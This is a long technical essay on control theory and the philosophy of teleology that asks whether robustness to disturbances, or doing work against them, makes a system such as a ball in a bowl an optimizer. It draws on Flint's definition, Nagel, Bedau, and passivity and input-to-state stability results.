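A ball released outside the rim of a real bowl does not return, so the bowl fails the test even without disturbances. Suppose the restoring force is x − x³, which turns outward beyond rims at x = 1 and x = −1. A slowly increasing push carries the ball over the rim once it exceeds 0.385, the greatest restoring force inside the bowl. If friction is very light, a constant push of about 0.27 applied suddenly is enough, because the ball overshoots its new resting point. With c = 0.1, a push of about 0.05 is enough if it always acts in the direction of motion.

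Inside the rim, the ball still satisfies the ISS estimate for small pushes and nearby starting states. Chaillet and colleagues observe that this local version is equivalent to local stability without disturbances. It is of little use to call the ball in a real bowl robust until someone works out which starting states and pushes the estimate covers.

A damped pendulum obeys θ'' + cθ' + sin θ = d, in units where gravity's greatest torque is 1. It has two rest positions, hanging and upright. A pendulum balanced exactly upright stays there if undisturbed, so it does not reach the hanging position from every starting state. Adding friction or choosing a different smooth force cannot make it do so. Sontag mentions Milnor's theorem that the set of states from which a smooth system settles at a single point must have the same shape, up to smooth deformation, as flat space. The pendulum's angle runs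 around a circle, so its full set of states does not have that shape.

A constant torque above 1 leaves the pendulum no rest position, so it spins for as long as the torque lasts. With light friction, a much smaller torque can sustain a spin that has already begun. A torque D supplies 2πD of energy per turn, and friction removes about 8c during the slowest complete turn, so D only has to exceed about 4c/π. With c = 0.1 and a torque of 0.2, a pendulum that starts at rest settles about 12 degrees from the vertical, while one that is already spinning fast enough continues at about 2 radians per unit of time. The same constant disturbance therefore has two lasting outcomes, depending on how the pendulum starts. The speed still stays bounded, because friction keeps it below (1 + D)/c plus a term that depends on the initial speed and decays over time.

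For systems like this, one can measure the distance to the nearest rest state instead of to one chosen target. Forni and Angeli extend iISS this way in *Characterizations of Integral Input-to-State Stability for systems with multiple invariant sets*. Their theory covers curved state spaces and systems with several separate sets that the undisturbed state never leaves once inside, and they apply it to mechanical examples. The resulting claim is weaker, because a push may move the system from one rest state to another without violating the bound.

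Passivity needs a careful check when a system has several states of lowest energy. A port-Hamiltonian model describes a system by its stored energy and its ports, which normally makes passivity easy to see. In *Singular Port-Hamiltonian Systems Beyond Passivity*, Sandberg, Hassan and Wu (2026) construct a voltage source with energy (x² − 1)²/8, which is lowest at both x = 1 and x = −1. If x starts at 2 and a resistor R is connected, the source loses its 1.125 units of stored energy and reaches x = 1 after a time of about 0.4R. The source is passive if its output voltage drops to zero there. If the voltage stays at 1, the source heats the resistor forever with no stored energy left, so it is not passive. The two versions differ only at the states of lowest energy, where the response to current is infinitely strong.

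### Friction that stops the ball too soon

The friction so far has been proportional to speed. Dry friction, like that of a block sliding on wood, has a roughly constant magnitude μ while the object moves, and it can hold the object still against any smaller force. In a parabolic bowl of stiffness k, a ball with such friction can stop anywhere within μ/k of the bottom. If k is 10 newtons per metre and μ is 0.2 newtons, the ball may come to rest up to 2 centimetres away. It does not approach the bottom from every starting point, so it fails the test with the bottom as its target.

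If there is also friction proportional to speed, the failure is mild. If we treat the dry friction as an extra push of at most μ, the earlier proof bounds the state by the usual two terms plus a constant. Sontag notes that this "practical" ISS is equivalent to ISS with a bounded set of states as the target instead of a single point. The ball returns to a region around the bottom, but not always to the same place in it.

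With dry friction alone, even a parabolic bowl fails when the push can exceed the friction force μ. The energy balance is dE/dt = d·v − μ|v|, so pushes smaller than μ cannot add energy. A push D larger than μ that always acts in the direction of motion increases the swing by 2(D − μ)/k every half-swing, without limit. In the example above, a push of 0.3 newtons adds 2 centimetres per half-swing. Friction proportional to speed prevents this because it removes energy from a fast ball faster than a bounded push can supply it.

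Elghazi, Jacob and Prieur (2026), in *Input-to-state stability of second-order port-Hamiltonian systems under nonlinear dynamic boundary feedback*, study a vibrating beam with a passive device attached to its end, either a physical vibration absorber or a controller that imitates one. Their theorem assumes that the device's spring is stiff enough for its potential energy to grow at least as fast as the square of the displacement, which excludes the funnel. It also assumes that the friction stays within fixed multiples of the speed, which excludes dry friction. Their main example has a spring that stiffens with distance. These conditions are sufficient but may be stricter than necessary. A single ball with a restoring force that grows like the square root of the distance is ISS, although its potential energy grows more slowly than the theorem allows.

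Their final bound uses the accumulated square of the disturbance, so it grows without limit under a push that never ends, like an iISS bound. But the proof also contains a stronger result. Over a fixed time T₀, the energy at the end is at most β₀ times the energy at the start, where β₀ is a constant below 1, plus an amount that depends only on the disturbance during that time. If the disturbance never exceeds D, this amount is at most C·T₀·D² for some constant C. Repeating the step gives a geometric series, so the long-run energy stays below a constant multiple of D²/(1 − β₀). The beam therefore also has a bound set by the largest disturbance, as ISS requires.

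## Does robustness to disturbances make the ball an optimizer?

A ball in a bowl with friction is an optimizer if an optimizer is any system that reaches a target from many starting points and still reaches it when disturbed. Some writers accept this and call the ball a weak optimizer. Others take it as proof that the definition leaves something out. Observing the ball's motion cannot settle the dispute, because a mass driven by a motor can respond to every push in exactly the same way.

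### A target, a basin and perturbations

In 2020, the AI alignment researcher Alex Flint proposed defining optimization by the behaviour of a whole physical system. He calls a system optimizing if it tends to move into a small set of configurations (the target set) from anywhere in a larger set (the basin of attraction), even when something perturbs it on the way. One of his examples is a team of builders shut in with materials and a blueprint. If someone takes down a wall at night, the builders rebuild it in the morning and still finish the house.

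Another example is a program that finds √2 by minimizing (x² − 2)². At each step it computes the slope at its current estimate and moves the estimate slightly downhill. If the move is 0.05 times the slope, an estimate of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.33, then 1.39. If someone overwrites the estimate with 2 during the run, the next value is 1.2, and the program continues toward √2. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. The basin is smaller than Flint supposes. He includes every number the computer can represent, but with this step size a start at −1 leads to −√2, and a start at 4 diverges.

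A ball in a valley also meets the definition, as Flint acknowledges. The valley is the basin, its lowest point is the target, and the ball still gets there if someone shoves it on the way down. Flint calls this a weak degree of optimization because the ball withstands changes to its position and velocity but little else. If someone turned it into a cube, it would stop rolling. A robot built to get the ball to the bottom could withstand much more. Flint sees a continuous gradient between the two, measured by how many kinds of perturbation a system withstands and how large they can be. A satellite is not on this scale, because a nudge puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back.

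Strictly speaking, the definition applies to the ball and the valley together. Flint thinks there is often no answer to which part does the optimizing, and he prefers the term "optimizing systems" to "optimizers".

### What input-to-state stability adds

One critic pointed out that the definition's clause about perturbations is redundant if a perturbation is a single change to the state. If someone moves the ball to another spot in the valley, that is the same as starting it there, and the definition already covers every starting point in the basin. The clause matters only if the disturbance lasts or changes something other than the state.

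Input-to-state stability (ISS) covers disturbances that last. The ball in the previous section's funnel returns to the bottom from every starting state, so it meets Flint's definition with the largest possible basin. But it is not ISS, because a steady push equal to the greatest restoring force drives it outward without limit. Sontag's explosive equation is more extreme. Its state also recovers from any single displacement, but a constant disturbance can send it to infinity in finite time. Conversely, every ISS system is an optimizing system in Flint's sense, because it approaches its target from every starting state when nothing disturbs it.

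ISS also gives a numerical bound, the gain, which Flint's definition lacks. But the gain doesn't work as the scale of optimization that Flint describes only in words. On that scale, a steel spring that gives by a millimetre under a newton would rank above a person whose outstretched hand gives by a centimetre under the same force, and nobody thinks the spring is the better optimizer.

The bound holds for one equation and for disturbances that enter it in one place. Tilting the bowl slightly has the same effect as a steady sideways force, so the bound covers a slight tilt. It doesn't cover turning the bowl over or replacing the ball with a cube. Flint's scale can include such changes, but he gives no rule for weighing one kind against another.

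### Persistence and plasticity

Philosophers of biology had a similar idea by the mid-twentieth century. They wanted to say what a bird looking for food has in common with a homing torpedo, without attributing intentions to the torpedo. Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950, and Ernest Nagel in 1961 and again in lectures of 1977, named two marks of goal-directed behaviour, plasticity and persistence. According to Tugby's *Teleology* (2024), behaviour is plastic if the system can reach its goal by different routes or from different starting positions, and persistent if the system compensates for changes that would otherwise keep it from the goal. Plasticity corresponds to Flint's basin, and persistence to his perturbations.

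A standard example is the water in a mammal's blood, which Bedau simplifies from Nagel in *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992). Water makes up about 90 per cent of the blood. If the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys adjust how fast they remove water, the muscles adjust how fast they release it, and the concentration returns to its usual value.

Nagel also gave a more formal version. Suppose a system is in its goal state, and one of its variables changes in a way that would take it out of that state if the others stayed the same. The system is directed toward the goal if the other variables then change in ways that keep it there or bring it back. The ball meets this condition through its velocity. When it is moved to one side and released, it would stay there if its velocity remained zero, but its velocity changes and carries it back toward the bottom. According to Tugby, Nagel also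 held that a system can be more or less goal-directed, depending on the range of changes it can compensate for.

Nagel didn't want to count a ball in a bowl as goal-directed, or a pendulum that swings back to its lowest point after a gust of wind disturbs it. If he did, he wrote, the term would apply to "well nigh all processes" and would no longer distinguish anything. So he added a condition about the independence of the variables involved, which he thought the ball would fail.

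Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes a 1961 passage in which Nagel, then less sure of the distinction between goal-directed and other systems, recalls that physicists before Newton regarded falling bodies as goal-directed because they believed each body had a natural place. Nagel concluded that it was an open question whether the current distinction always has an objective basis in how the systems are organized. ISS is a stability result, and Nagel also noted, as Suppes reports, that the search for such results in mechanics resembles biologists' arguments about persistence.

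Tugby considers the ball a less serious problem for such accounts than goals that a system never reaches. A missile that chases a decoy still has the ship as its goal, even though its path leads elsewhere. One remedy is to look at what the system would do in other circumstances. For example, we say that a dog pawing at the door of a cave wants to get out because it would leave if the door opened. But the dog might feel the cold outside and stay in, in which case the test gives the wrong goal.

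The ball under a steady push never reaches the bottom of the bowl either, but it would return there if the push stopped. The ISS estimate supports this claim because it covers all possible disturbances, including those that never happen. The estimate holds because of the shape of the bowl and the law of gravity. Unlike the dog, the ball can't change its mind, so the behavioural account fits it better. This is awkward for the account because it was meant to describe animals.

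### Accepting the ball

Since Nagel already allowed degrees of goal-directedness, Tugby wonders why we shouldn't accept that the ball is goal-directed, only less so than a homing missile. McShea and Babcock (2024) accept this in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*. Their field theory starts from the observation that goal-directed things move inside something much larger that guides them. They call this larger thing a field, which can be gravity or a chemical gradient in a pond. A bacterium swimming toward food can start anywhere in the gradient and recover when it drifts off course, because the gradient is present in all those places. The ball's relation to gravity is similar.

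McShea and Babcock write that the ball is literally goal-directed, although it isn't alive, and that it belongs on the same continuum as organisms. They place it at the bottom because the degree of goal-directedness depends on how many levels of guided things within guiding fields a system contains, and on how many such hierarchies run side by side. The ball has a single level, a solid object in a gravitational field with nothing relevant happening inside it. A bacterium has a further level within its own body. They contrast the ball at length with a dung beetle, which uses the light of the Milky Way to roll its ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line. The beetle's navigation alone involves several levels, and the beetle also has systems for avoiding obstacles, following odours, growing and repairing itself.

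Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, call a ball rolling down a funnel "to some degree teleological" because it reaches the bottom even if unevenness in the surface knocks it off its path. In their view, a ball in a tube only slightly wider than itself is not teleological, because it has almost no room to deviate. They also disagree with Sommerhoff and Nagel about persistence and plasticity, which they treat as signs of goal-directedness rather than its definition.

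This last step means that their scale doesn't measure robustness. Making the bowl steeper makes the ball harder to displace, but it adds no level of organization. The scale therefore avoids the absurd result of ranking springs above people, but it classifies some simple machines oddly. The ball's equation also describes a bead in a U-shaped tube. The tube prevents sideways deviations, but a bead moved along the tube returns as reliably as the ball does in the bowl. A mass on a spring obeys the same equation, but it is unclear whether it moves in a field at all. The spring is about as large as the mass and pulls on it from one side. That looks more like what Babcock and McShea call lateral direction, an influence between things of similar size, such as one billiard ball striking another. If so, the theory classifies the ball and the mass on a spring differently, although they move alike.

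### Bedau's pendulums

Bedau takes the opposite view of the same examples. He agrees that a marble in a bowl is persistent and plastic, but says it plainly has no goal. He calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem. Accepting them would conflict with common sense and give faulty systems the wrong goals. A broken thermostat that always brings the room to 30 degrees would have 30 degrees as its goal. Saying that a system has a goal whenever people care where it ends up doesn't solve the problem. Some undiscovered organisms surely have goals that interest no one, and a person may care very much whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl without giving it a goal.

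Bedau concludes that no amount of added complexity gives a goal to a system without one, such as a marble or a pendulum. He tests this by making pendulums more complicated. He first hangs the bob from a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature, then puts a magnet under a steel bob so that two separate forces pull it back. Eventually he takes a pendulum suspended from a balloon, hangs it from the bob of a second pendulum, powers an electromagnet from a distant waterfall, and lets the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge control the temperature. The result is still only a pendulum, although the causes of the bob's return are now numerous and very indirect.

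The pendulum examples are persuasive evidence against requiring complexity in general, but weaker evidence against requiring a particular kind of complexity, because none of Bedau's additions measures the bob's displacement and corrects for it. Bedau says in a note that accounts based on internal structure, such as feedback loops, lead to analogous conclusions, but the pendulum examples don't test any such account.

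Bedau thinks the marble in a bowl is not goal-directed because its return to the bottom is of no value to anything. To support this, he keeps the marble and the bowl the same and changes their surroundings. An animal might have an organ of balance that consists of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one, or people might use a marble in a bowl to check whether a surface is steady. The marble moves just as before, but its motion now benefits the animal or the people, and Bedau thinks it has become part of a goal-directed system. He argues that the benefit makes the difference, rather than the larger system, because a complex solar system could also contain a simple equilibrium system and neither would have a goal.

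Value in this sense requires a beneficiary whose interests do not depend on what a third party wants. Water is good for a plant because it helps the plant flourish. A steady inflow keeps the whirlpool in a draining bath going, but it isn't good for the whirlpool, which has no interests. Bedau presents value only as a necessary condition, and adds that it may be enough if a suitable person believed or intended the behaviour to be of value.

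Bedau's account has some appeal as an account of purpose, but it doesn't answer the question about optimizers. A door closer uses a spring and a damper to shut a door without slamming it. The device is useful, so on Bedau's account it is part of a goal-directed system that includes its users. If the building is abandoned and the wind keeps blowing the door open, the closer works exactly as it did before, but it no longer benefits anyone. So the presence of users can't determine whether it moves the door to its target in some stronger sense than settling.

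### A metal bar and too many attractors

Flint acknowledges that his concept is very close to an attractor, a state or set of states that a system approaches from nearby. Attractors are common, and several critics objected that almost anything would then qualify. One gave the example of a metal bar. If someone heats one end of an insulated iron bar 10 centimetres long, heat flows from the warm parts to the cool ones, and the unevenness eventually shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every 44 seconds. Briefly holding a flame to the middle just restarts the process. The target set consists of all uniform temperatures, and the basin contains every temperature distribution that doesn't melt the bar. The bar also passes the stronger test, because although a steady flame makes it hotter and hotter, its distance from the nearest uniform state stays within a bound set by the strength of the flame.

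Flint's discussion of the universe suggests a reply. The universe drifts toward maximal disorder, but he counts it as an extremely weak optimizing system at best because nearly all its possible configurations are already disordered, so the target set is almost as large as the basin. The same holds for the bar if we count arrangements of its atoms, because in nearly all arrangements with a given energy, a thermometer would detect no temperature differences along the bar.

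But this reply excludes the ball as well. When a ball settles from 30 centimetres out in a bowl with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, it turns 0.45 joules into heat. At room temperature, that multiplies the number of atomic arrangements available to the ball, the bowl and the air by roughly e to the power 10²⁰. The ball's own range of positions and velocities narrows, but by a negligible amount in comparison. So the ball moves toward a small target only if we describe it by position and velocity and leave out the heat. Flint insists elsewhere on analysing the complete physical system, down to the atoms of the computer that runs a program. By that standard the ball is not an optimizer, and neither is any other closed system whose entropy rises. He considers assuming an outside power source, or limiting how long the tendency must last, but neither changes the growth in the number of arrangements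 for the ball. Letting the heat escape would change it, but the system would then no longer be closed.

The choice of configuration space can also make a system look like a stronger optimizer than it is. One critic imagined adding any number of dummy variables that the dynamics always reset to zero. Each new variable enlarges the basin but not the target, so a trivial system can appear to be an arbitrarily powerful optimizer. The critic suggested choosing the simplest description, but doubted that two observers would always agree on which is simplest. ISS avoids this problem because it doesn't compare the sizes of target and basin. Adding variables that die away by themselves doesn't change the bound on the ball's position.

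ISS does depend on which states we call the target, and so does Flint's verdict on one of his own examples. He denies that balls rolling about on a billiard table are an optimizing system, because if someone moves one of them, they come to rest in a different arrangement. His verdict holds if the target is a particular arrangement, but not if it is the set of all arrangements in which every ball is at rest, because friction stops the balls whatever anyone does to them on the way. Flint can hardly object to a target set with many members, because his target set for a growing tree includes every full-grown shape it might take. The definition of an optimizing system doesn't make "a full-grown tree" a more natural target than "all balls at rest", though an observer may find it so.

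The definition also excludes some things that seem to be optimizers. For example, a program can minimize a function by deriving a formula for its slope and solving for the point where the slope is zero. It does this in one pass, so there is no estimate moving toward the answer that a perturbation could push off course.

### The bottle cap

Part of Flint's definition does exclude some systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier described optimization as a process that brings about outcomes that rank high in an agent's preferences and would rarely arise by themselves. Daniel Filan objected that such definitions could count a bottle cap as an optimizer. The cap keeps water in the bottle, and if each molecule could be inside or outside, only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements would have all the water inside.

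Flint replies that water in a capped bottle doesn't move from a larger set of configurations into a smaller one. It starts in the bottle and stays there, so the basin and the target are the same. A molecule taken out of the bottle doesn't tend to go back. Similarly, a raised edge keeps a ball on a level table but doesn't return a ball from the floor to the table.

The reply works for the cap, but it has the drawback of also excluding a machine that one reader imagined. This highly capable machine's only goal is to keep a chess set in a certain position for as long as possible, and it stops trying once someone has disturbed the set. Its basin and target coincide, as the cap's do, so Flint's definition excludes it however cleverly it keeps people away from the board. Requiring a return to the target therefore separates systems that settle into a state from systems that only hold one. It doesn't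 separate settling from anything more demanding, so it doesn't exclude the ball, which settles.

### Two machines with one equation

Put a mass m on a level track without friction. It has no preferred position, and a tap sends it sliding away for good. Now attach a motor with a sensor that reads the mass's position x and velocity v, and a controller that makes the motor apply the force −kx − cv. With an outside push d(t), Newton's second law gives

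m x'' = −kx − cx' + d(t), or m x'' + c x' + k x = d(t).

This equation describes both the ball in the bowl and a mass held by a spring of stiffness k and a damper with coefficient c. It has exactly one solution for any starting state and any course of pushes, so two machines that obey it will move in the same way if they start in the same state and receive the same pushes. No record of the pushes and the resulting motion can therefore show whether the motor or the spring produced that motion.

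Everything the earlier sections derived from the equation therefore holds for both machines. They have the same basin, gain and worst possible push. They also exchange the same energy with whoever pushes them, because the force and velocity at the port are the same. Although the motor has a power supply, with this control law nobody can extract more than ½mv² + ½kx² through the port, just as with the spring. The robot arm in the previous section relied on the same equivalence. A motor can also reproduce a bowl of any other shape if the controller replaces kx with the slope of that bowl's potential energy.

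Real motors fall short of this ideal. The controller takes time to respond, so the motor pushes according to where the mass was a moment ago. With a mass of 1 kilogram, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre and a damping coefficient of 1 newton-second per metre, a delay of just under a tenth of a second is enough to make the swings grow instead of fading. A motor also has a maximum force, and a steady push stronger than that drives the mass away. An observer might use these defects to recognize the motor, but they are hardly what makes it an optimizer, since they would be smaller in a better motor and springs have defects too.

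Any criterion that depends only on motion under pushes must classify the spring and the motor the same way. This applies to persistence and plasticity, to ISS, and to Flint's definition as long as the perturbations are pushes or displacements of the mass. One can call both machines optimizers, as Flint's scale suggests, or call neither one. But anyone who thinks the motor does something the spring does not has to look at more than the recorded motion.

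Bedau concludes that a system's causal dynamics do not decide whether it has a goal, which is a stronger claim than this argument supports. The two machines move in the same way, but from different causes. The motor draws on a power supply, while the spring returns only energy it has stored. The motor's force also depends on a measurement, and its sensor and controller are identifiable parts. Each of these differences has been proposed as the mark of an optimizer.

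We could also look beyond this pair for responses that no passive system can give. A motor with a different control law might produce motion that no arrangement of masses, springs and dampers could reproduce, and we could then detect the motor from the record alone. Another option is to interfere with something other than the mass, for example by unplugging the motor. The next tap then sends the motor-driven mass sliding away, while the mass on the spring still comes back.

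## Is the difference that an optimizer does work against disturbances?

A ball pushed from the bottom of its bowl returns using energy from the push, whereas one might say that an optimizer uses its own energy. For example, Flint's builders have to eat before they can rebuild the wall, and the motor that holds a mass in place stops working without power.

The idea predates the debate about optimizers. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), one of the founding essays of cybernetics, makes it the first division in a classification of behaviour. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy in its output. It is passive if that energy comes straight from the input, as with a thrown stone, or stays outside the object throughout, as with a soaring bird. In this scheme only active behaviour can be purposeful, and much of it is not. A clock, for example,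 runs in an orderly way, but its movement is not directed at any final condition.

The definition allows an active object to store energy from a fairly recent input, as long as the input doesn't drive the output directly. This makes the ball hard to classify. If someone pushes it up the wall, holds it there and lets go a minute later, it runs on stored energy, much as a wound clock does.

### Accounting for one joule

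Suppose a constant force of 1 newton pushes a mass on a spring with a stiffness of 1 newton per metre and some friction proportional to speed. The mass comes to rest 1 metre away, so the push has done 1 joule of work. The spring stores half a joule, and friction has turned the other half into heat. The split is the same for heavy and light friction. The even split comes from applying the full push at once. If the push grows slowly from zero to 1 newton, it does only half a joule of work, and the spring stores nearly all of it.

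Once the mass is at rest in its new position, neither the hand nor the spring does any mechanical work, however long the hand keeps pushing. When the push stops, the spring moves the mass back, and the stored half joule also ends up as heat.

The motor that copies the spring and the damper does no more mechanical work than they do. It absorbs 1 joule from the mass on the way out. On the way back, the imitated spring gives out half a joule and the imitated damper absorbs it.

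Unlike the spring, the motor uses energy to hold the mass still. Suppose it produces 10 newtons per ampere and its winding has a resistance of 2 ohms. Holding the mass against 1 newton then takes 0.1 amperes and 0.02 watts, or 1.2 joules a minute, all of which heats the wire. A thicker winding would use less energy, and a clamp would use none. Similarly, a person's arm tires from holding a shopping bag that a hook could hold for years. Using energy therefore doesn't make something an optimizer, since otherwise wasting more energy would make it a better one.

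### Available storage

A better version of the proposal looks at what a machine could deliver instead of what it happens to consume. In symbols, the available storage of a state z, or the most energy that anyone could extract from there, is

S(z) = the largest possible value of −∫ d·x' dt, integrated from 0 to T,

over all pushes d(t) and all durations T. The minus sign is there because d·x' counts energy going in. If no largest value exists, S(z) is the least upper bound, which may be infinite. By Willems' theorem, S(z) is finite for every state of a passive system. A system is active if S(z) is infinite for some state, and the proposal then says that an optimizer is active at its port.

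It is often enough to check that the available storage is finite at a single state. Van der Schaft (2017) proves in *Dissipative Systems Theory* that this suffices if pushes can bring the system from that state to every other. If another state could yield unlimited energy, one could use a finite amount of energy to reach it and then extract energy without limit, so the available storage at the first state would also be infinite. For the ball, the state to check can be rest at the bottom of the bowl, where the available storage is zero.

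An ideal motor that copies a spring is also passive, but a real one responds late, which can make it non-passive. Suppose the previous section's motor has a damping coefficient of 1 newton-second per metre and responds 10 milliseconds late. If someone shakes the mass 50 times a second, with a top speed of 1 metre per second, the damping force arrives half a cycle late, when the velocity has reversed, so it pushes the mass along instead of braking it. The motor delivers half a watt on average for as long as the shaking continues. Its available storage is therefore infinite, although the mass still settles when nobody shakes it. A shorter delay only raises the frequency at which this happens, unless real friction in the machine absorbs the energy. By this test, the motor would count as an optimizer because of a defect, and would no longer count as one if an engineer could remove the delay.

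### Active without a purpose, passive with one

The simplest active device pushes a mass in whatever direction it is already moving, with a force proportional to its speed. It has no target, and any small push makes the mass keep accelerating. A heater left on is active in a similar sense, with heat in place of mechanical energy. Willems treats a vessel of warm material as a dissipative system whose supply rate is the flow of heat. If the vessel contained a heater that never ran out of fuel, one could draw heat from it forever, but the heater would warm the vessel whether it was already hot or cold.

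Self-sustained oscillators are less clear-cut. Balthasar van der Pol, a Dutch physicist, studied electrical circuits that obey

x'' − μ(1 − x²)x' + x = d(t).

The middle term acts as negative friction when x is between −1 and 1 and as ordinary friction outside that range. If μ is small, almost every start leads to a steady swing with an amplitude of about 2. With μ = 0.1, a brake with a damping coefficient of 0.05 reduces the amplitude to about 1.4 and draws 0.05 units of power indefinitely, so the oscillator is active. It also recovers its swing after a nudge, so the swing is a target by Flint's definition. But if these properties make it an optimizer, then the hum of a badly built amplifier also counts as something achieved by optimization.

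Other machines have an obvious purpose and are still passive. Some cars have shock absorbers in which a computer adjusts the friction many times a second to keep the ride smooth. The computer may use cameras, maps and any algorithm, but the absorber's force always opposes the motion, so it can only take energy out of the wheel's movement. The battery powers only the computer and the valve that adjusts the friction.

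A second example is a robot arm. *Putting Energy Back in Control* (Ortega, van der Schaft and colleagues, 2001) analyses the usual spring-and-damper controller, with gravity cancelled as well. Lifting a 2-kilogram load by half a metre takes about 10 joules from the controller, and lowering it returns them. Because the energy supplied depends only on the arm's position, we can count it as part of a new stored energy that is lowest at the commanded position. If the controller imitates a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre and the arm is at rest half a metre from its commanded position, someone pushing the arm can extract at most 12.5 joules.

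An integral controller brings the mass back while the push continues. It can be active, but the difference between it and a spring is how fully each cancels the push.

### Rest states that cost power

A passive controller is not enough for some targets. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with two circuits, each made of a coil, a capacitor and a resistor. When the three are in series, the current stops once the capacitor reaches the desired voltage, and the controller doesn't have to supply anything more. A constant voltage source in series with another capacitor could serve as this controller.

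In the second circuit, the resistor is connected across the capacitor, so current leaks through it whenever the capacitor is charged. Holding 5 volts across 10 ohms takes 2.5 watts, or 9,000 joules an hour, so a controller with a finite energy store must eventually run out. Ortega and colleagues call this the dissipation obstacle. Their method of shaping the stored energy works only if the controller supplies no power at the desired rest state.

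A mechanical system held at a fixed position always meets this condition, because its velocity is zero. Keeping a mass moving at 2 metres per second against friction of 3 newton-seconds per metre, however, takes a continuous 12 watts. A heated house in winter has the same problem, because it loses heat while it is at the temperature its occupants want.

To get around the obstacle, Ortega and colleagues model the controller as a source whose energy has no lower limit. They couple it to the circuit through a connection that neither adds nor removes energy but varies with the circuit's state. The combined system still has a simple energy balance, but it is no longer passive. Such a balance can make a system look passive when it isn't. *Singular Port-Hamiltonian Systems Beyond Passivity*, by Sandberg and colleagues, describes a voltage source that looks passive but can heat a resistor forever.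 The source grew out of a controller for power inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current. A two-variable version oscillates at a chosen frequency and amplitude and can supply energy to a resistive load without limit. Its equations resemble a passive system's everywhere except on the set of states where it operates.

The obstacle does support part of the proposal, because whatever holds such a target needs a continuing supply of energy. But that supply is not enough to make a system an optimizer. If we connect the leaky circuit to a 5-volt battery that never runs down, with the coil between the battery and the capacitor, the capacitor settles at 5 volts from any starting charge and returns there after a disturbance. The circuit is even ISS, because its equations are linear and stable. It has a definite target and an active source that supplies power continuously, but the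 battery applies the same voltage whatever the capacitor does. The circuit settles just as the ball does, except that it draws 2.5 watts to stay settled.

### Who owns the battery?

A real battery stores a finite amount of energy, roughly 10,000 joules for an ordinary AA cell. If we draw the system's boundary around the cell, the motor and the controller, nobody can extract more than those 10,000 joules plus whatever energy the moving parts and springs hold. The available storage is therefore finite, which makes the machine passive. The same is true of a motor on mains power if the boundary includes the power station and its coal.

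We could also leave the cell outside the boundary and treat the wires as a second port. Any energy that leaves through the mechanical port must then have entered through the wires or been in the motor from the start, so the motor is again passive. It counts as active only if we leave the cell outside the boundary and don't count the energy that enters through the wires.

Sandberg, Delvenne and Doyle (2010), in *On Lossless Approximations, the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem, and Limitations of Measurements*, turn this observation into a construction. They build active devices from parts that lose and create no energy, plus an initial charge. Their simplest case is a negative resistor, which drives a current along instead of resisting it. Let u be the current into the device and −u the voltage it should produce, in amperes and volts. Add one variable, e, that represents the energy store, with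 energy ½e² and an initial charge E₀. The equations are

e' = −u²/√(2E₀), voltage = −u·e/√(2E₀), with e = √(2E₀) at the start.

The stored energy changes at the rate e·e' = −u²·e/√(2E₀), which equals voltage times current, so energy is conserved at every moment. The fraction e/√(2E₀) starts at 1, and while it stays close to 1, the device is nearly indistinguishable from a true negative resistor.

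With 1,000 joules stored and a steady current of 1 ampere, the voltage is 1 per cent too low after 20 seconds. After 2,000 seconds it reaches zero and the store is empty. If the current continues, the voltage changes sign and the current source begins to recharge the device. With a thousand times as much energy stored, the voltage takes more than five hours to fall by 1 per cent.

The construction extends to almost any system with smooth equations. Over a fixed period, the error in the imitated state shrinks at least as fast as 1/√E₀ as E₀ grows. The imitation must be nonlinear, because in a linear lossless system with a fixed start, any initial energy that can reach the port adds its own output regardless of the input. Imitating friction requires no initial energy. Sandberg, Delvenne and Doyle prove that linear lossless systems can imitate any linear dissipative system for any chosen length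 of time, if they have enough internal variables to absorb the energy that seems to vanish.

So an experiment of limited length and precision cannot establish that a machine is active in the strict sense. It would be sensible to measure instead whether the machine can deliver far more energy than the disturbances bring in, but a set mousetrap would have a very high ratio. A light touch releases hundreds of times the energy of the touch, and the trap then stays shut until someone resets it.

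### Work cycles

Biologists and philosophers of biology have a more careful version of the energy proposal. They want to explain agency, the capacity of organisms to act for themselves, without treating it as mysterious. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) raises the worry that talk of agency could disrupt the study of mechanisms. An account based on energy has an advantage here because researchers can measure fuel and work.

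In *Investigations* (2000), the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman requires an autonomous agent to reproduce itself and to carry out at least one work cycle. In a work cycle, a system delivers net work and returns to its starting state, as a steam engine does with each turn. A passive system cannot do this through a single port, because the net energy supplied to it over any closed path is never negative. The requirement also deals with part of the battery problem. A machine running on an AA cell does not return to its starting state, because the cell runs down. To complete the cycle, the machine must recharge the cell, so the analysis has to include the source of that energy.

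However, a steam engine also completes work cycles, and it hardly acts on its own behalf. Kauffman excludes it because it doesn't reproduce. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde) describes a related condition in the work of Kauffman and of Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno, which is that the system must direct energy into processes that it uses to keep directing energy. For example, a cell uses energy from food to pump ions across its membrane, and it also builds the pumps and the membrane. A steam engine doesn't meet this condition because it doesn't make its own parts.

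Barandiaran and colleagues object that even this account depends too much on what supplies the energy. Their example is the gliding bird, which Rosenblueth's essay had classed as passive. Suppose a 1-kilogram bird sinks through the air around it at 1 metre per second. In air that rises at 3 metres per second, it climbs at 2 and gains about 20 joules of potential energy every second, all from the air. The bird makes a few small wing movements to stay in the rising current and steer toward its destination. The same current lifts a dead leaf without any effort from the leaf. Someone using an energy account can cite the bird's small effort, but that effort didn't lift the bird, and saying that it caused the flight toward the target requires another notion of cause. The objection applies equally to the proposal about optimizers, since a glider with a good autopilot could reach its destination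 with very little power for the controls.

### The candle flame

Barandiaran and colleagues still require an agent to help sustain itself. They define an agent as an autonomous organization that does this by adaptively regulating its exchanges with its environment. *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* (Ball, 2023) describes a widely shared view of this kind, in which an agent actively maintains its identity while staying far from equilibrium. Equilibrium here is the state in which all flows of energy and matter have stopped, which the settled ball has reached and a living cell must avoid to stay alive.

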